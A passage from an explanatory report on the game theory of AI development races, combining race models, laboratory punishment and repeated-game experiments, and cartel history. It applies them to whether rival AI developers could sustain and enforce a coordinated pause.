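*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can make a race more dangerous by showing each other how far they have got. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't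 care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to two teams, with every capability in the range equally likely.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning, and in these two cases a small cut in safety improves that chance too little to be worth the danger. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak. With enmity at 1 and capabilities up to 2, it chooses a safety level of half its capability. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, the leader in the same case chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of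 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70 per cent chance of disaster, however capable the two teams are.

The zeros in the table aren't a practical goal, since they require a developer not to know its own abilities. Developers instead choose between secrecy and openness, and neither is always better in the model. Openness is worse in the first row and better in the second.

Emery-Xu and colleagues change one assumption, so that the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. A race is more decisive the more a small lead improves the odds of winning. In their main example, openness is safer than secrecy when a lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65 per cent chance of winning, and secrecy is safer in more decisive races. Openness reassures rivals that are far apart but alarms those that are close, and the alarm matters more when a small lead is likely to settle the race.

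They expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending rose sharply. If AI follows this pattern, developers should compare their progress early, because comparing it later may make a close race worse.

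Even a wide gap between rivals isn't always reassuring. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can see each other's progress and can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind deploys now if the two are bitter enemies and it has a fair chance of winning with its current technology. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then deploy something just as powerful at less risk. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, it waits, and the danger grows as it catches up. Learning that it is behind can therefore make a developer give up or make it reckless, depending partly on how much it hates to lose.

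A leader might prevent the gamble by sharing some of its discoveries in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that such a deal can hold where cash payments would fail. A leader that pays in cash has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to compete, and the laggard refuses the deal because it foresees this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that it can still threaten to resume racing. When the prize for winning is large, though, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

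Disclosing values and disclosing progress are thus different policies. Two developers that both put r at 0.25 need to learn that they share this fear, and learning it can only help them, but learning that they are a month apart in progress could make each of them hurry. Disclosing values without disclosing progress is often difficult, because test results that show why a developer is worried usually also show what its model can do.

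### What developers' leaders say

The leaders of AI developers have shown in public statements that they take catastrophe seriously, but their statements don't make clear which game they think they are playing. Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, have each put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. In the two-developer example, "non-zero" covers both 0.08, where a developer always builds, and 0.25, where it pauses if the chance that its rival will pause is greater than one in three. At exactly 10 per cent, a developer would be indifferent between building and pausing only if it were certain that its rival would pause.

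A precise figure wouldn't be enough either, because the point at which one game becomes the other also depends on how a leader weighs catastrophe against winning, and leaders rarely say how much they want to win.

Developers have said more about their intentions. When asked in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone joined, and that September rival leaders agreed with Amodei's call for pacing. Worried developers would say these things, but so would a developer set on winning. Public statements have one advantage over private assurances, because every leader knows the others have heard them. But no leader can see whether the others believe them.

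Commentators who argue about whether there is an AI race often confuse beliefs about a rival's progress with beliefs about its willingness to stop. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats a race between the United States and China as real and likely to intensify. Evidence that both are advancing quickly supports this, but it doesn't show whether either would keep going if the other stopped. Xi Jinping has spoken publicly of the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that China's leaders may be more worried than many Americans assume, though a public statement is weak evidence of what a government would do.

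A developer's actions are not much better evidence of its intentions than its statements are. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that hedging that seems reasonable to one side can look like aggression to another. A developer that calls for a slower pace while buying more chips may only be protecting itself in case its rivals refuse, but its rivals see a company preparing to race. They could tell the difference only if the developer did something that a company determined to win would give up too much by copying.

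## Costly punishment: what it sustains and how it fails

Costly punishment means giving up some of your own payoff to reduce another player's. A developer that has paused while its rival builds might want to punish the rival, and people in laboratory experiments often punish free riders. Economists usually study punishment by adding a second stage to the public goods game, in which players see what each of the others contributed and can then pay to take money away from them.

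The standard design comes from *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999). Groups of four played with the usual 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 per token. After each round's contributions, a player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others, and every point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

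Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each. If each contributor spends one token to assign one point, the free rider drops to 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned.

In a one-off game, a purely selfish player would not pay to punish anyone. Contributions have already been made by the second stage, so punishing costs money and brings nothing back. In a repeated game, punishment might persuade the target to contribute more in later rounds, but it cannot have this effect in the last round. Selfish players who understand this expect no punishment in the last round and contribute nothing in it. That removes any reason to punish in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory therefore predicts that adding the second stage will not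 change contributions.

Punishment made a large difference in the experiment. The 112 students in the main sessions each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in fixed groups and others in groups reshuffled every round.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
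| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as players could punish and dropped as soon as they no longer could. Players evidently expected others to punish free riders, and adjusted before they had time to learn from experience.

### Why would anyone pay to punish?

Players in a fixed group might punish free riders to make their group cooperate more in later rounds. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions in which nobody met the same person twice. Players punished free riders about as heavily as in the ordinary reshuffled groups, even in the last round. Elster (2005) points out that only third parties benefit if a punished free rider then behaves better, which is why economists call such punishment "altruistic punishment".

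The motive for punishing is probably closer to anger than to altruism. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who gave 2 tokens. Their median anger, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6 when the rest of the group had given between 14 and 18 tokens and 4 when the rest had given between 3 and 7. Real punishment followed the same pattern. In the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two-thirds of their earnings, while those near the average received few. Punished players in these groups raised their next contribution 89 per cent of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

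Dislike of inequality would also lead people to punish someone who got ahead by free riding. Fehr and Schmidt showed that with a punishment stage, even a minority of fair-minded players can enforce full cooperation. Among developers, one careful company might in principle get several others to keep to a pause. But any player can punish, including those who want to punish cooperators.

### Punishing the people who contribute

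In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, again for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Groups stayed together, and each token spent on punishment removed 3 from the target, who didn't learn who had punished them. Punishment counted as antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table lists some of the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

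| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish had no significant effect on contributions. Students punished free riders to a broadly similar extent everywhere, so the difference between cities came mostly from how much they punished contributors. This antisocial punishment also went with lower contributions within cities, which makes it less likely that some other difference between cities explains the link. Among groups from the same city that started with equal contributions and punished free riders equally, each extra point of antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per player.

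Revenge explains some antisocial punishment. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also found less antisocial punishment in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those where people disapprove more of tax evasion and fare dodging. Informal punishment therefore seems to work best alongside good formal enforcement, rather than as a substitute for it.

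Players may also punish to get ahead of the target, since a player who pays 1 token to remove 3 gains 2 tokens relative to the target. Students playing for small sums have little reason to care about this relative gain, but companies competing for the same customers do. A developer can gain from weakening a rival however careful the rival has been, which should worry anyone who hopes that AI developers will police each other.

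### When the punished can hit back

In most of these experiments, players could not identify a punisher and retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to retaliate. In six fixed groups, contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 with punishment and retaliation, but with retaliation they had fallen to 2.7 by the last round. In a comparison session with punishment but no retaliation, contributions averaged 14.8 tokens.

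Players retaliated against only 30 per cent of the punishments in these fixed groups, though usually at least as harshly as they had been punished. The fear of retaliation probably did more harm than retaliation itself. Players punished less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, although there was more free riding to punish. Free riders also responded less to punishment, and only 30 per cent raised their contribution after being punished. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only six groups, and three in the comparison session.

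A longer experiment found that contributions can survive retaliation even if the benefits don't. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared three versions of the game over 30 rounds, with ten groups in each. One version had no punishment, and another had a single anonymous punishment stage. In the third, players kept the same identification numbers throughout and could keep punishing each other within a round until nobody was willing or able to continue.

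| Average over the last 15 rounds | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous stage | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Open-ended retaliation | 12.5 | 24.3 |

When players could retaliate, some groups spent so much on feuds that their earnings were not significantly higher than those of groups with no punishment. Earnings also didn't differ significantly between punishment with and without retaliation, so the experiment doesn't prove that retaliation destroys the gain. It does show that high contributions are poor evidence that a group is better off. Members of a safety agreement could likewise keep testing at a high level while losing money and goodwill in disputes.

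### When players punish the wrong person

Records of what people contributed can also be wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time a contributor is recorded as a free rider, or a free rider as a contributor. Three players give everything and together assign three punishment points to anyone who seems to have given nothing. If the fourth player contributes, false accusations reduce that player's average earnings from 32 tokens to 31.0. If the fourth player free rides, the average is 32.1, so three points no longer deter free riding as they did with accurate records. Four points would, but they would take 12.8 tokens from a falsely accused contributor, more than the 12 that a player gains from the group's cooperation.

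In experiments, punishment works poorly when people have inaccurate information about what others contributed. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found in 2010 that people keep punishing even when that information is very inaccurate, and that punishment then fails to establish cooperation and makes groups poorer. Ambrus and Greiner found in 2012 that in long games where contributors could look like free riders, punishment of ordinary strength lowered earnings. Much harsher punishment raised cooperation, but earnings only returned to roughly the level reached without punishment.

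### Do groups end up better off?

Even with accurate records and no retaliation, punishment lowers earnings at first. In Fehr and Gächter's first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that couldn't. Those with fixed membership were ahead from the fourth round and earned about 20 per cent more in the last one, while reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to get ahead. Gächter, Renner and Sefton found in 2008 that over 50 rounds punishment raised both earnings and cooperation, because players who contribute reliably rarely need punishing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Dreber and colleagues studied the same year, punishment increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most tended to punish least.

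Punishment can also help a group recover from a bad start. In a public goods game where early decisions carried over into later rounds, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that first contributions strongly predicted a group's overall success only when players could not punish.

The best evidence on how often punishment raises earnings comes from Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including its length, the size of the group and whether players could talk, and tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' money, but it lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. In a second set of tests, earnings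 fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. Contributions in these games were already high without punishment, so there was less room for improvement than in Fehr and Gächter's groups.

The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around the averages, from a fall of 44 per cent to a rise of 29 per cent in the second set of tests. Whether players could talk was more than three times as useful for predicting the result as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk, perhaps because talking lets them agree on what deserves punishment. The amount of damage a punishment did for its price made almost no difference.

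The effect of punishment proved very hard to predict by intuition. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results. Nobody did better than a fairly simple statistical model, and the academics were no more accurate than the public. According to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), the researchers don't see their findings as direct policy advice, because real settings differ so much from these games. AI developers can talk to each other and will deal with each other for years. These conditions are favourable, but they don't justify confidence that punishment would help developers on balance.

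### Paying for a sanctioning body in advance

Players can also pay into a common fund for punishing free riders. They pay before they know who will break the rules, so nobody has to decide in the heat of the moment whether a punishment is worth its cost, and a punished player has no single opponent to retaliate against. But the fund costs money even when nobody free rides. If four players each pay 1 token a round, they spend 40 tokens over ten rounds, whereas individual punishers spend nothing in a round without free riding.

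Members may also be tempted to contribute to the project but leave others to pay for enforcement. In a 2010 model by Sigmund and colleagues, sanctioning bodies take hold when they also punish members who don't pay for them. Likewise, in a 2012 experiment by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, most people preferred such a body to punishing individually, as long as it also punished non-payers. People may need time to see the benefit of any kind of punishment. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between a group with individual punishment and one without. Most started in the group without it, but nearly all eventually switched.

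A sanctioning body can also start with small penalties. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations, and found that they usually had graduated sanctions, with small penalties for a first offence and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. This limits the harm from false accusations. If records are wrong 10 per cent of the time and a heavy penalty follows only two apparent offences in a row, an honest contributor receives it about 1 per cent of the time and a constant free rider 81 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a developer whose safety work is hard for outsiders to observe might look careless every time.

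### What could one developer do to another?

Developers cannot directly deduct a tenth of a rival's earnings. The actions open to them were mostly designed for other purposes, and they differ in how well they would work as punishment.

| Action | Can the penalty fit the offence? | Could it pass for ordinary competition? | How might the rival retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Yes, it can range from a mild remark to a detailed accusation | Often, since criticising a rival also attracts its customers | Criticism in return, at little cost to either |
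| Withholding shared findings | Partly, by holding back some findings or all of them | Sometimes, since companies keep secrets anyway | Withholding its own findings, which is easy and immediate |
| Hiring away staff | Hardly, since losing a few key people can do lasting damage | Almost always | Hiring in the other direction |
| Lobbying for stricter rules | Rarely, since rules usually bind every developer | Usually, if the rules would hurt the rival more | Lobbying against the rules |
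| Lawsuits | Partly, since a court sets the damages but not the cost of defending the case | Often, since companies also sue for commercial advantage | A countersuit |

A penalty deters only if the rival expects to avoid it by cooperating. Hiring away a rival's best researchers does not deter, because a developer benefits from it whether or not the rival cooperates. The rival has no reason to think that cooperating would stop the hiring, or even to realise that the hiring is a punishment. A developer can make its intention clearer by announcing beforehand what it will do and under what conditions, and by choosing a penalty it would not otherwise benefit from.

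Withholding findings has a clear meaning if developers normally share them, but it can harm the punisher as much as the target. Suppose both developers in the two-developer example are building at r = 0.20, and one has a safety finding that would reduce r to 0.15. If it withholds the finding out of anger and doesn't use it either, each developer loses 0.45 on average. Even if it uses the finding to make its own system safer, the rival's system could still cause a catastrophe that harms both. Developers would do better to withhold commercially useful research and keep sharing what they know about dangers.

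Public criticism is the most promising of the five for a first offence, because it takes little effort and a developer can adjust its strength. Herrmann and colleagues cite evidence that disapproval without a fine can lead low contributors to give more. But a competitor's accusation is easy to dismiss as marketing, so it should come with evidence outsiders can check.

Even a severe penalty could fail if developers feared retaliation for imposing it. In the prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.05, if a paused developer were certain to impose a loss of 0.8 on a rival that built, building alone would be worth −0.3 instead of 0.5, and the game would become an assurance game with a confidence threshold of 0.76. If fear made the paused developer punish only half the time, the expected loss would be 0.4, which is too small to end the prisoner's dilemma, as with the earlier flat penalty of that size. Mistakes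 would also weaken the threat. If punishment were otherwise certain but developers mistook a pause for building, or the reverse, 10 per cent of the time, the threshold would rise from 0.76 to 0.87.

A developer that breaks a pause may also be the one best able to retaliate. Nikiforakis suggests that free riders outside experiments are often stronger than the people they exploit, which would make cooperators even less willing to punish them. In a race, breaking the pause adds to a developer's strength, because it gains a better model to sell and more money for lawyers, researchers and lobbyists while its paused rival falls behind. Punishment therefore has to come before the lead grows, or from someone who isn't competing.

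The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could take on some of this enforcement if its members agreed on what counts as a breach and funded the enforcement before anyone committed one. It could begin with a private warning, publish its findings if the breach continued, and finally exclude the member from joint research. Exclusion would matter little to a developer far enough ahead to manage without the others, so the body would need to act before any member gained that much of a lead.

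## Repeated dealings when rivals' conduct is hard to see

A developer can punish a rival for breaking a pause by ending its own pause, which requires no fines or enforcement body. If the two will face the same choice with each new generation of models, losing the other's future restraint may outweigh what either gains by building today. This is the standard explanation of how selfish players cooperate. It requires that the players keep dealing with each other for long enough and see each other's conduct clearly enough, and AI developers may meet neither condition.

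### How long a future is long enough?

Suppose the two developers play the game at r = 0.05 once per model generation. As before, building alone gives 0.5, pausing alone −1.4 and mutual building −0.45. These payoffs include a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so repeating the game requires a large simplification: that the developers can recover from a catastrophe, as they might from a very damaging accident but not from extinction. After each generation, the developers face the same choice again with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability.

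The harshest strategy is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call "grim trigger". A developer pauses until its rival builds, then builds in every later generation. Against such a rival, a developer that keeps pausing gets 0. One that builds gets 0.5 at once and −0.45 in each later generation, of which it can expect δ/(1 − δ). Building therefore doesn't pay if

0.45 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5,

which holds when δ is at least 0.53. That corresponds to about 2.1 generations on average, counting the present one. The threat is credible because once both developers are building, neither gains by pausing alone.

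Shorter retaliation can also work. At a continuation probability of 0.8, building for two generations and then returning to pausing is enough, since it takes 0.45 × (0.8 + 0.64), or about 0.65, from a developer that gained 0.5. At 0.6, three generations of building are needed. A single generation is never enough, because it takes away at most 0.45.

However, building in every generation is also an equilibrium, so each developer still has to guess which one its rival has in mind. Let p be the probability that the rival follows permanent retaliation, and suppose that otherwise it always builds. A developer that starts by pausing loses 0.95 in the first generation if the rival always builds, and gains 0.45 × δ/(1 − δ) − 0.5 if the rival retaliates. Weighing these by their probabilities, pausing is better when

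p > (1 − δ) × (1 − r)/(9r).

This is the confidence threshold from the single game, multiplied by 1 − δ. At r = 0.05 the single-game threshold is 2.11, above the maximum probability of 1. A continuation probability of 0.6 lowers it to 0.84, and 0.8 lowers it to 0.42. Repetition also helps in an assurance game. At r = 0.12, a continuation probability of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.81 to 0.41.

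In laboratory games, the confidence a player needs in their partner matters more than whether a cooperative equilibrium exists. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated with a random end. By their seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of people opened with cooperation where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it couldn't. But results varied widely among the games that had a cooperative equilibrium. 86 per cent of players opened with cooperation in a game where they needed to be only 5 per cent confident in their partner, while almost nobody did in a game where they needed to be 80 per cent confident.

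When the required confidence was above one half, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played once, and they cooperated often only when it was very low. If Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for people playing their fifteenth repeated game are applied to the two-developer example at r = 0.05, about 28 per cent would open with a pause at a continuation probability of 0.6, and about 44 per cent at 0.8.

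Even these figures may be too high for AI developers. People learn the value of a long future by playing many repeated games, but developers are in their first AI race and will not get that practice. For one set of payoffs, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased predicted cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first repeated game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth.

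### Mistakes and forgiveness

Permanent retaliation deters well, but a single mistake can end cooperation for good. If each of two developers builds by mistake in 5 per cent of generations, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does so within five generations, after which both build forever. If they retaliate only after the same developer breaches twice in a row, the chance that mistakes trigger retaliation within five generations falls to about 2 per cent.

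In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle such mistakes. They had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main sessions, a computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not whether the partner had meant it. Cooperating cost the player something and gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times as much.

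People adapted to the errors by becoming more lenient. In the three versions with a cooperative equilibrium, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two-thirds of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many also returned to cooperation after punishing. The table shows what several strategies would have earned against the mix of strategies people used.

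| Points per repeated game | Benefit 1.5 times cost | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Permanent retaliation | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Retaliate once after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |

Leniency pays well when cooperation is valuable and costs money when cooperation is barely worthwhile. Unlimited leniency is never best. The result seems solid, because FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports a successful replication published in 2016. Encouragingly for companies, the players' leniency also seems to have been strategic, since how much they gave away in a separate sharing game didn't predict it.

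At r = 0.05, the two-developer example is near the unfavourable end of the table. Relative to the value of mutual restraint, the temptation to build lies between those in the first two columns, and the loss from pausing alone is slightly larger than in either. Leniency becomes more promising as r approaches 0.10, where the temptation disappears. But a developer that retaliates only after two breaches in a row can't deter a rival that builds in every second generation, and Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that alternating in this way does better than the table's lenient strategy when everyone else uses that strategy. A safer rule would forgive one breach but count later ones even if they weren't consecutive.

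### When nobody can see who cheated

Developers often can't see their rivals' choices, only the results. If a rival's new model is surprisingly good, the rival may have broken an agreement to limit training, or it may have found a better algorithm. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. The classic analysis is Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), in which firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but no firm can observe what the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak.

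The firms can still cooperate by agreeing on a trigger price. As long as the price stays above it, they all restrict output. If the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then restrict output again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and all the firms know this. They have to compete anyway, because a firm that expected the others to excuse low prices would overproduce and blame weak demand.

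The same logic applies to the two-developer example. Suppose δ is 0.8 and r is 0.05. After each generation, both developers see either good or bad news about whether someone built. They get bad news 10 per cent of the time even when both have paused. After bad news, both build for a fixed number of generations and then return to pausing.

| Chance that building produces bad news | Shortest retaliation that deters | Share of generations spent retaliating |
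|---|---|---|
| Always, with no false alarms | 2 generations | None |
| 90% | 3 | 23% |
| 70% | 4 | 29% |
| 50% | 15 | 60% |
| Below about 49% | None is long enough | – |

The last column shows the long-run average when neither developer ever cheats. With poor monitoring, two honest developers would spend most of their time racing. They would still do better than if they raced constantly, but each period of retaliation would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Better information would therefore help them more than harsher threats.

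Experiments suggest that people can start cooperating under imperfect monitoring but struggle to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe one in which partners chose how much effort to put into a joint project and then saw only whether it had succeeded. Many opened with high effort, but far fewer pairs had both partners still cooperating in the last round, which is consistent with failures setting off retaliation. In another experiment, people became slower to punish and quicker to forgive as their information got worse, but cooperation still fell.

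### What cartels do instead of fighting

Cartels provide the best field evidence on how rivals cooperate without courts. Members agree to charge more or produce less, each gains by secretly breaking the agreement, and none can sue another for breaking it. Cartels aim to overcharge customers, but their members have to keep one another from cheating, much as AI developers would in a pause.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies covering hundreds of cartels and found average lifetimes of roughly four to ten years. Lifetimes varied widely among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s. Many collapsed within a year, about twice as many lasted between four and six years, and a few survived for two decades. Some of the recorded lifetimes are too long, because a cartel can continue on paper after it has stopped affecting prices, just as a safety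 pledge could remain in place after it has stopped affecting what developers do.

Secret cheating, the main danger in the theory, ended fewer than 10 per cent of the cartels in 19 detailed industry studies. New competitors disrupted just over a third, and arguments over how to divide the gains ended about a quarter. War and legal action caused most of the remaining breakdowns with a known cause. Broader statistical studies attribute 24 to 59 per cent of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement", but this category also includes failed bargaining.

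Cheating may be a minor cause of cartel breakdown partly because successful cartels work hard to prevent it. They set up joint sales agencies, report their figures to one another and hire outsiders to check them. Many needed several attempts to learn how to do this. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade without much success before forming a cartel with better controls in 1894, and its successor, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years.

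Price wars of the kind Green and Porter describe seem to be a poor substitute for such organisation. When members of an international bromine cartel broke the rules, the firms usually negotiated a payment from the offender to the others. A later study by Levenstein and Suslow, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had planned how to handle changes in demand, and more likely to collapse without antitrust action if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may be a symptom as well as a cause, since a cartel in trouble has more cheating to punish. The study also found that a cartel's survival depended on how much its members valued future profits, while market interest rates made no difference. An AI developer that is running out of money may likewise care little whether its rivals show restraint in two years' time.

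The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s, is a clear example of a cartel that relied more on communication than on retaliation. In *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) reconstructed how it worked from detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The Institute enforced a code of standard business practices, which Genesove and Mullin describe in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, but it never fixed prices or output. When every refiner sold on the same terms, a secret discount was easier to notice.

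Refiners did cheat. When they suspected a member, they discussed the evidence at a meeting, where the accused firm could dispute the facts or argue that the rules allowed its conduct. They also explained their plans at meetings in advance so that others wouldn't mistake an innocent change for cheating. When they concluded that someone had cheated, the others generally ignored or matched the breach rather than abandon the agreement. Matching a breach removes much of the cheat's gain but leaves the rest of the agreement in place, a milder response than the retaliation in most models of collusion.

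Developers could copy much of this. They could agree on what counts as the start of a training run, report computing use in the same units, and announce unusual purchases before rivals discover them. Regular meetings where developers could explain suspicious results would reduce false alarms, and so reduce the retaliation needed to deter real breaches.

New competitors are a greater worry. A cartel's high prices attract outsiders, and a pause would similarly give developers who hadn't joined it time to catch up and a chance to win customers. Cartels sometimes respond by inviting the newcomer to join, but then they have to renegotiate everyone's share.

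Researchers also see only some of the cartels that existed. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), for instance, covers more than 500 that the US Justice Department had prosecuted since 1961. Prosecutors may miss the best-organised cartels, which would make cartels look more fragile than they are. But attempts that fail within weeks leave few records, which would make cartels look more durable. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The industry studies add another bias, because historians tend to choose cartels with long or eventful lives. So a five-year average doesn't mean that developers who agree to a pause can expect it to last five years. The evidence about methods is more useful because it shows what lasting cartels did, though not how many others tried the same things and failed.

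Cartels also have an advantage over a pause because their members see the benefit of cooperating in every quarter's profits. A developer that pauses sees its lost sales but can only estimate the accidents it avoided.

### What if someone may soon win?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that every call for a coordinated pause assumes rivals will keep dealing with each other, but that the race to superintelligence has an "absorbing state", an outcome that ends the game forever. A developer that has won has no reason to fear what its rivals would do in the next generation.

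The size of this problem depends on how soon someone might win. If the two developers would otherwise meet again with probability 0.9 and r is 0.05, the confidence threshold is 0.21. Adding a 15 per cent chance in each generation that an outsider wins while they pause lowers the continuation probability to about 0.77 and raises the threshold to 0.50. If that chance is 42 per cent, pausing is no longer an equilibrium.

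Breaking the pause may also let a developer win. If a developer that builds alone has a 50 per cent chance of getting beyond retaliation, the lowest continuation probability that can sustain a pause rises from 0.53 to 0.69. This calculation gives no extra value to a permanent victory, which could be worth far more than one generation's lead.

If everyone knows which generation will be the last, and that generation is a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels from the end, just as the threat of punishment does among selfish players. People in experiments don't reason all the way back, but Dal Bó and Fréchette say cooperation typically collapses near the end of games with a known last round.

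But the last generation may well be more dangerous than the earlier ones, which could keep the pause from failing. Suppose r is 0.05 now but will be 0.20 in the final generation. That generation is then an assurance game, in which each developer gets 0 if both pause and −1.8 if both build. A developer that builds now gains 0.5, but it loses 1.8 later if its breach turns the final generation into a race. The threat of such a race deters it if the chance of reaching the final generation is at least 28 per cent. The threat is weak, however, because both developers would do better at that point to ignore the breach and pause.

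*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* is therefore right that future dealings deter less as the race nears its end, but that doesn't make a pause impossible. The weaker deterrent matters most if developers think the last step is fairly safe. If they all think it is dangerous, a pause depends more on their confidence in one another than on the prospect of future dealings.

### Models that rivals never see

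Rivals notice when a developer releases a model, but not when it trains one and keeps it for its own researchers. An agreement to delay releases is therefore much easier to monitor than one to delay development. A developer could even honor a release delay while using its secret model to speed up work on the next model.

Secrecy lets a developer keep gaining from a breach until its rival retaliates. In the two-developer example at r = 0.05, suppose the rival discovers the breach after k generations and then retaliates permanently. The developer gains 0.5 in each hidden generation, so the threat deters it only if δᵏ is at least 0.53, where δ is the continuation probability. With immediate discovery (k = 1), δ has to be at least 0.53. If discovery takes two generations, δ has to be at least 0.73, and if it takes three, 0.81. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a pause could therefore survive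 two generations of secrecy but not three.

Hidden models also make good conduct harder to prove. A developer that has paused can't use its public releases to show that it isn't training in secret, so its rivals may retaliate against a breach that never happened. Leniency works well when mistakes are visible, but it is dangerous here because a rival that forgives one breach may have missed earlier ones. Developers that want to be forgiving first need to make hidden work easier to see, for example by letting outside evaluators inspect internal models.

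## Experiments that put people and language models in an AI race

The laboratory evidence so far comes from games about tokens, offers and effort. A small group of researchers has instead built a game about an AI race, first as a mathematical model and then as an experiment.

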